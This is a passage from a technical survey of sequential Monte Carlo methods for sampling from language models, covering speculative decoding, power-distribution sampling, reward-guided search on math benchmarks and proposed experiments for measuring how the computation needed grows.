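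Their second theorem also assumes a known list of distributions that includes the target. If the logarithm of the list's length grows more slowly than H², a program can sample with fewer than order H² queries. In effect, it uses what it learns at some prefixes to rule out candidates and correct V̂ at others. This condition seems hard to meet for neural networks. At H = 1,000, H² is one million, while listing every possible setting of a network with 82 million 16-bit parameters gives a list whose length has a base-2 logarithm of about 1.3 billion. The useful part of that list may be far smaller. The theorem also takes the constant-factor V̂ as given, so it reduces a number of queries that was already polynomial and leaves open how hard it is to learn an adequate V̂ in the first place.

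## Targets whose intermediate weights need no training

For some targets, V̂ needs no training because a program can calculate a weight for every prefix from a language model's probabilities or from a hand-written rule. But these weights don't always equal V*, and where they differ, the sampler still lacks information about the rest of the response.

### A small model drafting for a large one

If the base model is a small, fast language model and the target is the output distribution of a large one, then V* of a prefix is the large model's probability of the prefix divided by the small model's. This is the same kind of ratio that gave a consistent V̂ earlier, and running both models on the prefix gives its value exactly.

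The large model can generate text by itself, so the reason to use SMC here is speed. Generating a token with a large model is slow mainly because the hardware has to load all the parameters from memory, so scoring several existing tokens takes about as long as generating one. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts K tokens, the large model checks them in a single pass, and the program discards everything after the first rejected token. The output follows the large model's distribution exactly, but an early rejection wastes most of the draft.

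Emara, Barba da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo*, replaced the rejections with weights. Each round has four steps:

1. The small model extends each of N particles by K tokens.
2. The large model scores all the drafts in one pass and adds one token of its own to each.
3. The program multiplies each particle's weight by the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the K drafted tokens.
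4. If the effective sample size is too low, the program resamples.

Every round adds K + 1 tokens to each particle. As long as loading the parameters takes most of the time, the theoretical speed-up over ordinary generation is (K + 1)/(ρK + 1), where ρ is the size of the small model relative to the large one. For models with one billion and eight billion parameters and K = 8, the speed-up is 4.5. The number of particles does not affect it until there are too many tokens to score in one pass, which happens above 32 particles for a single request, by the estimate that Emara and colleagues use.

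With Llama models of 1 and 70 billion parameters on four GPUs, the method generated 342 tokens per second, 5.2 times as fast as ordinary generation and 2.36 times as fast as an optimised version of speculative decoding. In tests of smaller models on a single GPU, across four benchmarks, the settings that stayed within three percentage points of speculative decoding's accuracy were 1.16 to 2.53 times as fast. Some faster settings lost more accuracy.

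Benchmark accuracy only loosely tests whether the output has the right distribution, and the error bounds in the paper cover one round at a time. But the main SMC bound of Golowich and colleagues applies to a whole run if the program resamples after every round. Because the values are exact, every χ²_h is zero and the error is at most H·√(C_act/N), where H is the number of rounds and C_act is the largest probability ratio for one draft.

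The number of particles needed now grows exponentially with the length of a draft instead of the length of the response. Emara and colleagues show that if the tokens are independent and each has a chi-squared divergence of χ², the effective sample size of N particles after one round of K-token drafts is about N/(1 + χ²)^K. For χ² = 0.1, that is 22% of the particles with 16-token drafts and 5% with 32-token drafts. The user can keep this loss small by choosing a shorter draft.

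### Why low temperature misses the power distribution

The power distribution raises the base model's probability of each whole response to a power α greater than 1 and rescales:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α

It makes likely responses even more likely. Karan and Du proposed sampling from it to improve reasoning without training, because they believed that reinforcement learning mostly concentrates probability on good responses the model could already produce.

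The score here is π_ref(y)^(α−1), which a program can calculate for any finished response. For a prefix, the exact value is a product of two factors:

V*(prefix) = π_ref(prefix)^(α−1) · (sum over completions of π_ref(completion | prefix)^α)

The first factor needs no extra computation. The second is large if the model puts most of its probability on one or two continuations of the prefix, and small if it spreads its probability over many. Calculating the second factor exactly requires summing over every possible completion.

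Sampling each token at temperature 1/α raises the next-token probabilities to the power α and rescales them, but leaves out the second factor. Suppose a model starts with token A 60% of the time and follows it with one of 100 equally likely tokens. It starts with B the other 40% of the time and always follows it with the same token. For α = 2, low-temperature sampling picks A with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. Under the power distribution, the 100 responses that start with A have a total weight of 100 × 0.006² = 0.0036, compared with 0.16 for the one that starts with B, so the correct probability of A is only 2%. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) shows that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for responses of two tokens.

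### Power-SMC

*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) uses the free factor alone as the twist, so V̂(prefix) = π_ref(prefix)^(α−1). Drawing token v multiplies the particle's weight by p(v)^α/q(v), where p(v) is the token's probability under the base model and q(v) is its probability under the proposal.

They prove that sampling at temperature 1/α, the locally optimal proposal for this twist, gives this factor a lower variance than any other proposal that doesn't use future tokens. The factor's average is the sum of p(v)^α over the vocabulary, whatever the proposal q is. Its average square is the sum of p(v)^(2α)/q(v), which is smallest only when q is proportional to p(v)^α. Every token then gives the same factor, Σ p(v)^α.

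In the example with A and B, SMC with this proposal also starts with A 69% of the time. At the second token, it multiplies the weights of particles that chose A by 0.01 and leaves the weights of those that chose B unchanged, which brings A's share back to the correct 2% on average. The correction comes one token late because the base model's uncertainty appears at the second token.

The weights still vary between particles because the next-token distribution is more spread out after some prefixes than after others. The logarithm of a particle's accumulated weight is (1 − α) times the sum of the Rényi entropies of its next-token distributions, where Rényi entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For α = 4, a step where one token has probability 1 leaves the weight unchanged, while a step with two equally likely tokens divides it by eight. A particle with ten more of these two-token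 steps than another ends up with about a billionth of the other's weight.

To limit this early in the response, Azizi and colleagues raise the exponent gradually from 1 to α over the first 100 tokens. At each increase, they multiply each weight by the prefix's probability raised to the size of the increase. These factors combine to give the full power, so the final target is the same. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 64 particles, the gradual schedule increased the effective sample size after 64 tokens from 14.5 to 27.5 and accuracy from 74.0% to 76.2%. Stretching the schedule to 400 tokens reduced accuracy to 75.4%, and turning off resampling reduced it to 72.6%.

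No schedule can supply the missing factor in the worst case. Suppose a model writes 50 fair random bits. If they match one secret sequence, it continues with 50 zeros. Otherwise, it writes 50 more random bits. For α = 2, the response made of the secret sequence and 50 zeros has weight (2^−50)² = 2^−100. The roughly 2^100 other responses have weight 2^−200 each, for a total of about 2^−100. The power distribution therefore puts about half its probability on a single response, but the first 50 next-token distributions are the same for every prefix and don't help find it. A sampler that can only query the model would have to examine at least about 2×10^14 prefixes to come within 1/3 of the target in total variation.

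Real models may give more warning than this one. Azizi and colleagues tested four models with α = 4, 64 particles and responses of up to 2,048 tokens. The benchmarks were MATH500, GSM8K (school-level word problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). These are the percentages solved by Qwen2.5-7B, with the time taken on MATH500 relative to ordinary sampling:

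| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | GPQA | HumanEval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 60.7 | 21.7 | 64.0 | 1 |
| Temperature 1/α | 62.8 | 77.0 | 29.3 | 72.0 | 1.24 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 70.6 | 84.5 | 31.8 | 76.2 | 28.30 |
| Power-SMC | 71.5 | 84.8 | 33.3 | 78.1 | 1.61 |

The Metropolis–Hastings method, from Karan and Du, repeatedly picks a position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the result. Each rewrite can start only after the previous one is finished. Power-SMC was 17.6 times as fast here, and about 5 to 40 times as fast across all the models and benchmarks. It had the highest accuracy of the training-free methods in 13 of 16 cases.

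Power-SMC generates 64 responses in parallel on hardware that would otherwise be partly idle, so its relative time of 1.61 understates how much computation it adds. Low-temperature sampling alone accounts for 60% of Power-SMC's gain on MATH500, even though it samples from the wrong distribution. Higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a method samples accurately from the power distribution.

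Ji and colleagues instead estimate the missing factor by sampling possible continuations at each step, which they report takes 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary sampling. On Qwen2.5-7B, their accuracy was close to Power-SMC's. On GPQA with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it was 37.4% compared with 33.3%.

### Lost diversity and its remedies

Resampling in Power-SMC favours prefixes that are predictable under the model, which do not necessarily lead to correct answers. Under the usual resampling rule, a particle with a quarter of the average weight has a 75% chance of disappearing, along with any correct solution it would have reached.

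*Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses a gentler resampling rule called Chopthin. It removes some of the lightest particles at random, splits the heaviest, and leaves the rest unchanged. The resulting weights are still unequal, but none is more than about 5.8 times another. Like ordinary resampling, Chopthin preserves each particle's weight on average.

In a test with 32 particles on MATH500, the final population averaged 15.2 distinct responses, up from 13.0. Across three models and five benchmarks, the share of problems with at least one correct response in the population rose in 13 of the 15 model-benchmark pairs. But accuracy often didn't improve when the program drew its answer according to the weights. Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that the weights don't favour correct responses on these benchmarks.

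They therefore choose the answer supported by the most distinct responses. This combination matched or beat Power-SMC in 14 of 15 cases, by up to 10.6 points. Voting seems to account for much of the gain, because when both resampling rules used it, Chopthin won nine cases, tied two and lost four. The winning answer is also no longer a sample from the power distribution.

A majority vote can pick a different answer from the one most likely under exact sampling from the power distribution. *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three lines of reasoning, each with probability 0.2, lead to answer a, and one with probability 0.4 leads to answer b. Under the model, a has a total probability of 60% and b has 40%, so a vote over many samples would probably pick a. For α = 2, the weights are 3 × 0.2² = 0.12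 for a and 0.4² = 0.16 for b, so b is more likely under the power distribution.

The proposed alternative first adds up the support for each answer, then sharpens the distribution over answers. It applies a separate, usually much smaller exponent to the reasoning. A small exponent matters for long responses. If the log probabilities of two lines of reasoning differ by 400 nats, an exponent of 1.005 changes their relative weight by a factor of about 7, while an exponent of 4 changes it by e^1200.

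Wang and colleagues also change the sampler to resample before drawing the next token, so copies of a prefix can diverge immediately. On the hardest benchmark, they split 16 particles into eight "islands" of two and resample only within each island, which guarantees that at least eight of the original lines survive.

That benchmark had 60 competition problems and allowed responses of up to 16,384 tokens. Power-SMC, also with 16 particles, did worse than ordinary sampling for all three models:

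| Model | Ordinary sampling | Power-SMC | Separate sharpening with islands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59.4 | 48.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6 | 47.2 | 77.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 39.4 | 34.4 | 57.8 |

For Qwen3-8B, sharpening only the answers, and not the reasoning, gave the same 77.2%. The improvement on these problems may therefore come entirely from combining the answers, so it doesn't show that sampling from a sharpened reasoning distribution helps.

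Metropolis–Hastings can recover a lost approach by rewriting a response from an early position. The original version chooses positions uniformly at random, so in a long response it mostly rewrites details. Zhou and colleagues instead choose positions where the model's uncertainty jumps, such as where it chooses between two proof strategies. In a simplified tree model of reasoning, they prove that the number of rewrites needed depends on the number of these decisions, not the number of tokens. On Qwen2.5-7B, their method was more accurate than SMC on MATH500, HumanEval and GPQA.

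### Constraints that a program can check

If the target is the base model conditioned on obeying a rule, a hand-written check of the prefix can stand in for V*. How well this works depends on when a violation becomes visible.

When the rule is a list of permitted words, the program can detect a violation as soon as it occurs. It can give a prefix weight 1 if all its words are on the list and 0 otherwise. This is similar to forbidding c in the three-token example, except that all surviving prefixes in that example were equally promising. In ordinary text, one opening may lead to a permitted next word 80% of the time and another only 20%. The check gives both openings weight 1, and SMC corrects their relative weights after the next word. If such differences always show up within a few words, the correction comes quickly and the amount of computation can stay polynomial.

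A requirement to include something is harder, because an unfinished response that lacks it may still include it later. In *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026) steer small models to use particular English constructions in conversations with learners. One target is "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in -ing. While the model is writing, a simple text search raises the weight of prefixes that contain "enjoy". At the end, a parser checks that the whole construction is present. The search doesn't show which of two prefixes without "enjoy" is more likely to lead to it.

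McCurdy and colleagues first tested five constructions, each in five conversation topics. SMC raised the success rate of a model with 0.5 billion parameters from 58% to as much as 98%, as judged by a language model. The best earlier result was 96.3%, from a model 140 times as large. They also had large models write the checking programs, which extended the method to hundreds of constructions without training.

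This result is useful for software that has to run on a phone, but it provides little evidence about whether computation must grow exponentially with KL divergence, because a success rate of 58% corresponds to a divergence of only about 0.5 nats. If every task had that success rate, five independent responses would include a success 98.7% of the time. The program also returned the particle with the highest weight, which doesn't give a sample from the target.

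Late confirmation matters more when a text must meet many requirements. If every sentence must contain a rare construction, a program that checks each sentence as it ends can redraw only the ones that fail. If the program can check only the finished text, the number of samples it needs is again exponential in the KL divergence, as with whole-response sampling.

### Combining language models

An ensemble combines several language models, or one model with several prompts. The simplest kind averages their probabilities for whole responses. The probability of a prefix is then the same average of the models' prefix probabilities, so V* needs no training. A program can sample exactly from this ensemble by picking one of the models at random and generating the whole response with it.

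Multiplying the probabilities instead favours responses that all the models find likely. For two models, with the first as the base model, the exact value is

V*(prefix) = (second model's probability of the prefix) · (sum over completions of the product of both models' probabilities)

The first factor takes no extra computation, but the second measures how well the models will agree on the rest of the response. If the two models are identical, the target is the power distribution with α = 2.

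Multiplying next-token probabilities and rescaling at every step leaves out the second factor, as lowering the temperature does. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with GPT-2 and the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Combining token by token gives too much probability to "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after both prompts. Combining whole responses gives more probability to "Carl Sagan". Over 200 completions, the probabilities from a prompt asking for a favourite "physicist and author" had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-response probabilities and 0.090 with the token-by-token ones.

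Chan and colleagues use SMC to approximate the whole-response version. Products and other combinations that favour agreement did better than averaging probabilities on a range of text-generation tasks, and more particles sometimes improved the results further. The average is easy to sample because its sum over completions is always known, as with a single language model. For products, powers and requirements that a program can confirm only late, the prefix weights need no training, but the sampler still has to estimate that sum or wait for later tokens to reveal it.

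## What experiments on language models show

For most targets of interest, nobody can compute V* or efficiently draw exact samples, so it is hard to measure how far a sampler's output is from the target. Golowich and colleagues therefore tested SMC on a target that is easy to sample from.

### Switching prompts

In their experiments, the base model is a language model given one prompt, and the target is the same model given another prompt. The score of a response is the ratio of its two probabilities:

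τ(y) = P(y | target prompt) / P(y | base prompt)

Multiplying the base probability by this score gives the target probability, so Z is exactly 1. As with a small model drafting for a large one, V* of a prefix is the ratio of the prefix's target probability to its base probability, which can be computed exactly by running the model under both prompts. The model samples directly from the target when given the target prompt, so SMC is unnecessary here, but the experimenters can compare SMC's output with true samples and make V̂ as accurate or inaccurate as they like.

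The experiments used a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and the responses in the two main tests were 32 or 64 tokens long. Total variation distance is impractical to measure over so many possible responses, so Golowich and colleagues used a weaker measure of sampling error. At each position, they compared the average log probability that the model gives to SMC's tokens with the average it gives to tokens from the target. They added up the absolute differences over all positions, under both prompts. The result is zero if the two distributions match, but it can also be zero if they differ and their tokens have the same average log probabilities.

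One test varied how much the target differs from the base model. The base prompt asked for a short story, and 50 target prompts asked for the same story in different styles. SMC used exact values and 32 particles to generate 32 tokens. The test used the average KL divergence per token in place of C_act, which was impractical to compute. The sampling error rose clearly with this divergence, as the theory predicts when the base model is the proposal.

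However, every response had 32 tokens, so the total KL divergence was always 32 times the divergence per token. The test therefore can't show whether the error depends on the total or on the divergence per token. The case for step-by-step sampling depends on this distinction, and testing it would require responses of different lengths.

A separate test varied the accuracy of V̂. The base and target prompts were now identical, for example a request for a scene in which a dragon negotiates peace with the last human kingdom. Each of 50 versions of V̂ was distorted towards a different style, such as a news article:

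V̂(prefix of length h) = V*(prefix) · [ P(prefix | wrong style) / P(prefix | target prompt) ]^(α·(1 − h/H))

The exponent shrinks to zero by the last token, where V̂ equals the true score. The main version used α = 2 and H = 64, so at the halfway point the exponent is 1 and the intermediate target is the distribution of the first 32 tokens of a news article. SMC therefore fills its population with openings in the wrong style and has only the second half of the response in which to correct this. This is a milder form of the earlier example in which V̂ undervalues proofs by contradiction until halfway.

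Golowich and colleagues ran SMC 200 times for each V̂, with 32 particles. They compared the sampling error with the KL divergence between the true distribution of 32-token prefixes and the intermediate target. They used KL because their estimates of χ²_h, the quantity in their theorem, varied too much to be useful. The correlation between sampling error and KL was 0.81, and results were similar with other prompts and with α = 1.

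Because the two prompts were identical, one ordinary response from the base model would have been an exact sample, so all the error came from the guidance. The test confirms that a misleading V̂ does more harm the further it is from V*, but it doesn't involve any difficult sampling.

A third test compared SMC with two baselines while varying the number of particles from 2 to 128, using 50 combinations of prompts and α = 1. The baselines were value-guided decoding, which the paper calls sequential importance sampling, and best-of-N, which draws N complete responses from the base model and keeps the highest-scoring one. SMC consistently had a lower sampling error than both, and its error fell as the number of particles grew.

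Best-of-N is a weak baseline for this purpose because it always picks the highest-scoring response instead of choosing in proportion to the scores. The comparison leaves out whole-response importance sampling, the method whose exponential sample requirement is in question.

The tests support the direction of the theory's predictions but not its quantitative bounds. With 32 particles and 64 tokens, the main SMC bound is at least 64/√32, or about 11, even with exact values and C_act = 1, so it is uninformative. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that their particle counts were too small for the output distribution to be close to the target. The values of χ²_h were far larger than N, yet SMC used V̂ effectively, which the existing theorems don't explain.

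### Mathematics problems

Golowich and colleagues also tested SMC on MATH500 and on problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition. The base model was a Qwen2.5 model with about one billion parameters, and V̂ was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model trained to judge partial solutions.

The program resampled after blocks of up to 64 tokens on MATH500 and 128 on AIME. The reward model often gave unreliable scores when a partial solution stopped mid-sentence or mid-formula, so the program cut each block at its last line break, full stop or similar mark. At the end, it returned the particle with the highest score.

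Averages over a benchmark can hide problems on which a method does worse, so SMC and best-of-N were each run 100 times on every problem, with N = 32. SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-N on the vast majority of MATH500 problems and did better on most AIME problems.

At the same N, SMC uses more reward-model computation than best-of-N. Best-of-N scores each response once, while SMC scores it after every block, which can mean 32 or more evaluations for a solution of 2,048 tokens. Golowich and colleagues identify these evaluations as the main bottleneck. Reusing the reward model's earlier computation on a prefix would reduce the difference.

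A further experiment tested whether a more accurate V̂ leads to more correct answers. For ten MATH500 problems, the researchers changed a temperature to make the reward model's scores sharper or flatter, estimated the divergence χ²_h for each version, and measured how often a randomly chosen final particle was correct. A larger divergence often went with higher accuracy, although the theory suggests it should go with worse results.

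### A faithful sample or one correct answer

Golowich and colleagues suspect that sharper scores eliminate wrong partial solutions more effectively but also eliminate some kinds of correct solution. Losing those kinds makes χ²_h very large but doesn't hurt someone who needs only one correct answer.

Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time, with half of its correct proofs using induction and half using contradiction. Compare two versions of V̂:

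| V̂ | χ²_h | Error in total variation | Share of correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact for induction, zero for contradiction | Infinite | 0.5 | 100% |
| The same value for every response | At most 9 | 0.9 | 10% |

The table covers the case with many particles and no check of the final answer other than V̂. The version with infinite divergence always gives a correct proof, while the one with a modest divergence is no better than the base model.

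The main SMC theorem requires the true score at the last step, so it doesn't cover this second version. The mathematics experiments don't meet that requirement either, since the reward model also scores the finished solutions. If it gives high scores to a certain kind of wrong answer, more particles will make SMC better at finding such answers.

To find one correct answer, a sampler needs to cover only some part of the target, but to sample faithfully, it must cover every part in the right proportion. Golowich and colleagues suggest basing a theory of mathematical problem-solving on the weaker requirement. Rohatgi and colleagues take a step in this direction by proving that VGB covers all but a small fraction of the target, though this is still more than finding one correct answer requires. For now, benchmark accuracy can't show that a method samples from π*, because a method with a large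 sampling error may still solve many problems.

### Particle methods with process reward models

Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, tested SMC with the same process reward model on four small language models. Each method generated 64 responses per problem. Besides best-of-N, they compared SMC with several beam searches running in parallel, each of which keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions instead of sampling among them. These are the percentages of MATH500 problems solved:

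| Model | One response | Weighted best-of-N | Parallel beam search | SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8 | 47.8 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 59.0 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

The gains are large for the Llama models, but for the Qwen models SMC's advantage over beam search is about the size of the standard error for 500 problems. SMC also did best on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, but it never led beam search by more than two.

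Puri and colleagues report that SMC needed 4 to 16 times fewer responses than beam search to reach the same accuracy. With Llama-3.1-8B, 8 particles did as well as a beam search with a budget of 128. Both methods use the reward model throughout, so this comparison is fairer than the one with best-of-N. In a test on 100 problems, one of the other reward models did worse when there were few particles but caught up when there were many, which fits the theory that extra particles can compensate for a less accurate V̂.

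The advantage of sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) has been attributed to its tolerance of errors in the reward model. Beam search treats the model's scores as exact and can return solutions that score well but are wrong, while SMC can continue lower-scoring solutions.

Their algorithm also differs from the SMC in the theorems because it resamples at every step in proportion to the exponential of the current score, whereas the standard weight is the ratio of the new V̂ to the old one. Suppose one partial solution scores 0.8 and another 0.4, and neither score changes for ten steps. The standard weights would favour the better solution by a factor of two in total. Resampling on the exponential of the score favours it by a factor of e^0.4 at every step, or about 55 over ten steps. The procedure therefore targets a different distribution from π*, one that favours responses that score highly throughout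 generation.

### Estimating the future by looking ahead

Another way to guide SMC is to estimate V* during sampling by letting the base model continue each partial response. Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Quality*, did this for three seven-billion-parameter models. They ran SMC with 16 particles and resampled when the effective sample size was low. They then proposed a new last block for each low-scoring duplicate and decided whether to accept it with a Metropolis–Hastings rule that compares two short continuations of the old version with two of the new one.

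The expected final weight, given the prefix, is provably the best estimate of the final weight in mean squared error. Estimating that expectation from a limited number of continuations adds error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of continuations. When successes are rare, lookahead has the same difficulty as other rollouts.

These are the percentages solved, with plain SMC using the same rewards but neither lookahead nor rewriting:

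| Model | Benchmark | Best-of-N | Plain SMC | With lookahead and rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 65.0 | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 60.9 | 78.7 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 68.4 | 75.6 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 51.2 | 75.0 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH500 | 42.0 | 51.6 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | HumanEval | 43.3 | 62.8 | 78.1 |

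The comparison with best-of-N is not a fair test of resampling. In the test where Markovic-Voronov and colleagues describe how best-of-N chose a response, it ranked responses by their probability under the model, while SMC used a reward. On HumanEval, that reward included running unit tests on the code. If these are the tests that decide the benchmark score, running them on every finished response would also greatly improve best-of-N.

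The comparison between the two versions of SMC is more informative because both use the same rewards. On 82 HumanEval tasks, plain SMC reached 73% with 16 particles and didn't improve with up to 128. The full method, which adds lookahead and rewriting, kept improving and reached 94%, using about 144,000 tokens per problem. The experiment doesn't test the two additions separately, so the gain may come largely from rewriting bad blocks.

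The full method also uses different target distributions for its SMC weights and its rewriting rule, so there is no reason to expect its output to follow either distribution.

### When the particles collapse

In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that the method from *Rollout Roulette*, which several of them had helped develop, often commits to a few partial solutions too early. On 128 MATH500 problems, they took partial solutions of 1,000 tokens and estimated how often the model went on to a correct answer. The reward model's scores were consistently higher than these success rates.

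The damage occurs when early scores differ more between particles than their real chances of success do. An overestimate shared by all particles would do no harm. Resampling on the same scores at every step may make the damage worse, as in the example with scores of 0.8 and 0.4.

Giannone and colleagues changed the resampling rule for the first half of the steps. When the effective sample size falls to half the number of particles or below, their program flattens the resampling probabilities so that more partial solutions survive. They tested this on AIME 2025 with Qwen3-1.7B, without the model's built-in reasoning mode. These are the percentages solved with two limits on response length:

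| Token limit | One response | Best-of-N | SMC | SMC with flatter resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 18.9 |
| 12,000 | 16.6 | 28.8 | 26.6 | 38.9 |

SMC did better than best-of-N at the shorter limit but slightly worse at the longer one, where it tended to converge on short answers. We would expect this if errors in the guidance build up along a response. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 26.6% and 28.8% is less than one problem.

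Accuracy correlated strongly with effective sample size in these experiments, although a constant V̂ would also keep effective sample size high. Giannone and colleagues note that their method helps less as the number of particles grows and can't correct a reward model that is consistently wrong.

Collapse may be a greater risk when there is no reward model. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) guides the particles by the model's own uncertainty. According to the paper, a single brief drop in uncertainty could, in theory, cause all the particles to copy one flawed line of reasoning, so the method adjusts the resampling weights to prevent this.

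Flattening the scores helped on AIME, while sharpening them often helped on the ten MATH500 problems. Feng and colleagues' square-root twist, which also flattens the scores, solved more problems than the unmodified values. These results may be compatible, because sharp scores remove errors quickly if the reward model can detect them, but are risky early in a long solution, when the scores carry little information. No experiment has yet varied solution length, sharpness and reward-model accuracy together.

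### How far the mathematics results reach

Most of these benchmarks are too easy to test whether a method avoids exponential growth in computation. If a model solves a problem a quarter of the time, the target distribution is only 1.4 nats from the model's own. Even at a success rate of 1%, 64 independent responses include a correct one about 47% of the time. On many problems, best-of-N probably fails because the reward model picks the wrong response, not because the model never generates a correct one. Reducing computation by a factor of 4 or 16 in this range is useful, but it doesn't show how computation grows when the divergence reaches 20 or 50 nats.

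The experiments with VGB, learned twists and Power-SMC also didn't measure how much computation a sampler needs for a fixed sampling error as the KL divergence grows.

### An experiment that would measure the cost

Prompt switching could provide this measurement if the responses varied in length. Suppose the target differs from the base model by 0.1 nats per token. Whole-response importance sampling would then need roughly these numbers of responses, if the log ratio stays near its average:

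| Tokens | KL divergence (nats) | Whole responses |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.2 | 25 |
| 64 | 6.4 | 600 |
| 128 | 12.8 | 360,000 |
| 256 | 25.6 | 1.3×10^11 |

An experimenter could measure the first three rows directly and find how many particles SMC needs to reach the same accuracy at each length. If the argument for step-by-step sampling is right, the number of particles SMC needs with good values should grow only polynomially with length.

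Prompt switching makes Z exactly 1, so the error in an estimate of Z can be measured directly. This gives a practical check on accuracy, because half the estimate's average absolute relative error is an upper bound on the total variation error. Since the estimate is unbiased, this bound equals the average amount by which the estimate falls below 1, counting runs that overestimate Z as zero.

This shortfall always lies between 0 and 1, so a few hundred runs are enough to estimate it to within a few percentage points. The same calculation works for whole-response importance sampling. The calculation gives only an upper limit on the error. To get a lower limit, the experimenter should also train a classifier to tell the sampler's responses from real target samples. If the classifier is right 55% of the time on a balanced set of new examples, the total variation distance is at least about 0.1.

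The prompts would need to be chosen carefully, because once a story reads like a news article, the model will probably continue in that style under either prompt, and later tokens will add little to the KL divergence. One solution is to have the model write many short stories separately, each from its own pair of prompts, and join them. The KL divergence then grows in proportion to the number of stories, but the text loses the long-range dependence that makes real problems hard.

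An experimenter could test imperfect guidance by multiplying the exact value of each prefix by either 2 or 1/2, chosen by a fixed pseudo-random rule. The resulting estimate, V̂, stays within a factor of two of the exact value at every length, as the polynomial bounds assume. For contrast, the experimenter could also test a V̂ distorted towards the wrong style, whose error can grow with length.

The last stage would replace these artificial values with a trained network and count the computation used for training. The network would have to learn only from the base model's responses and their scores, without access to the target prompt. The experimenter would then measure how much training each length needs to reach the same sampling error. If that amount grew exponentially with length, this training method would have moved the exponential computation from sampling to training V̂, though another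 method might still do better.

A similar test in mathematics could use problems that a small model solves between once in ten tries and once in a million. At one in a million, the target distribution is 13.8 nats from the model's own distribution, and sampling whole responses can still produce a few correct solutions for comparison. The value model would have to learn from other problems, so the test would also show whether guidance learned on easy problems still works on much harder ones.
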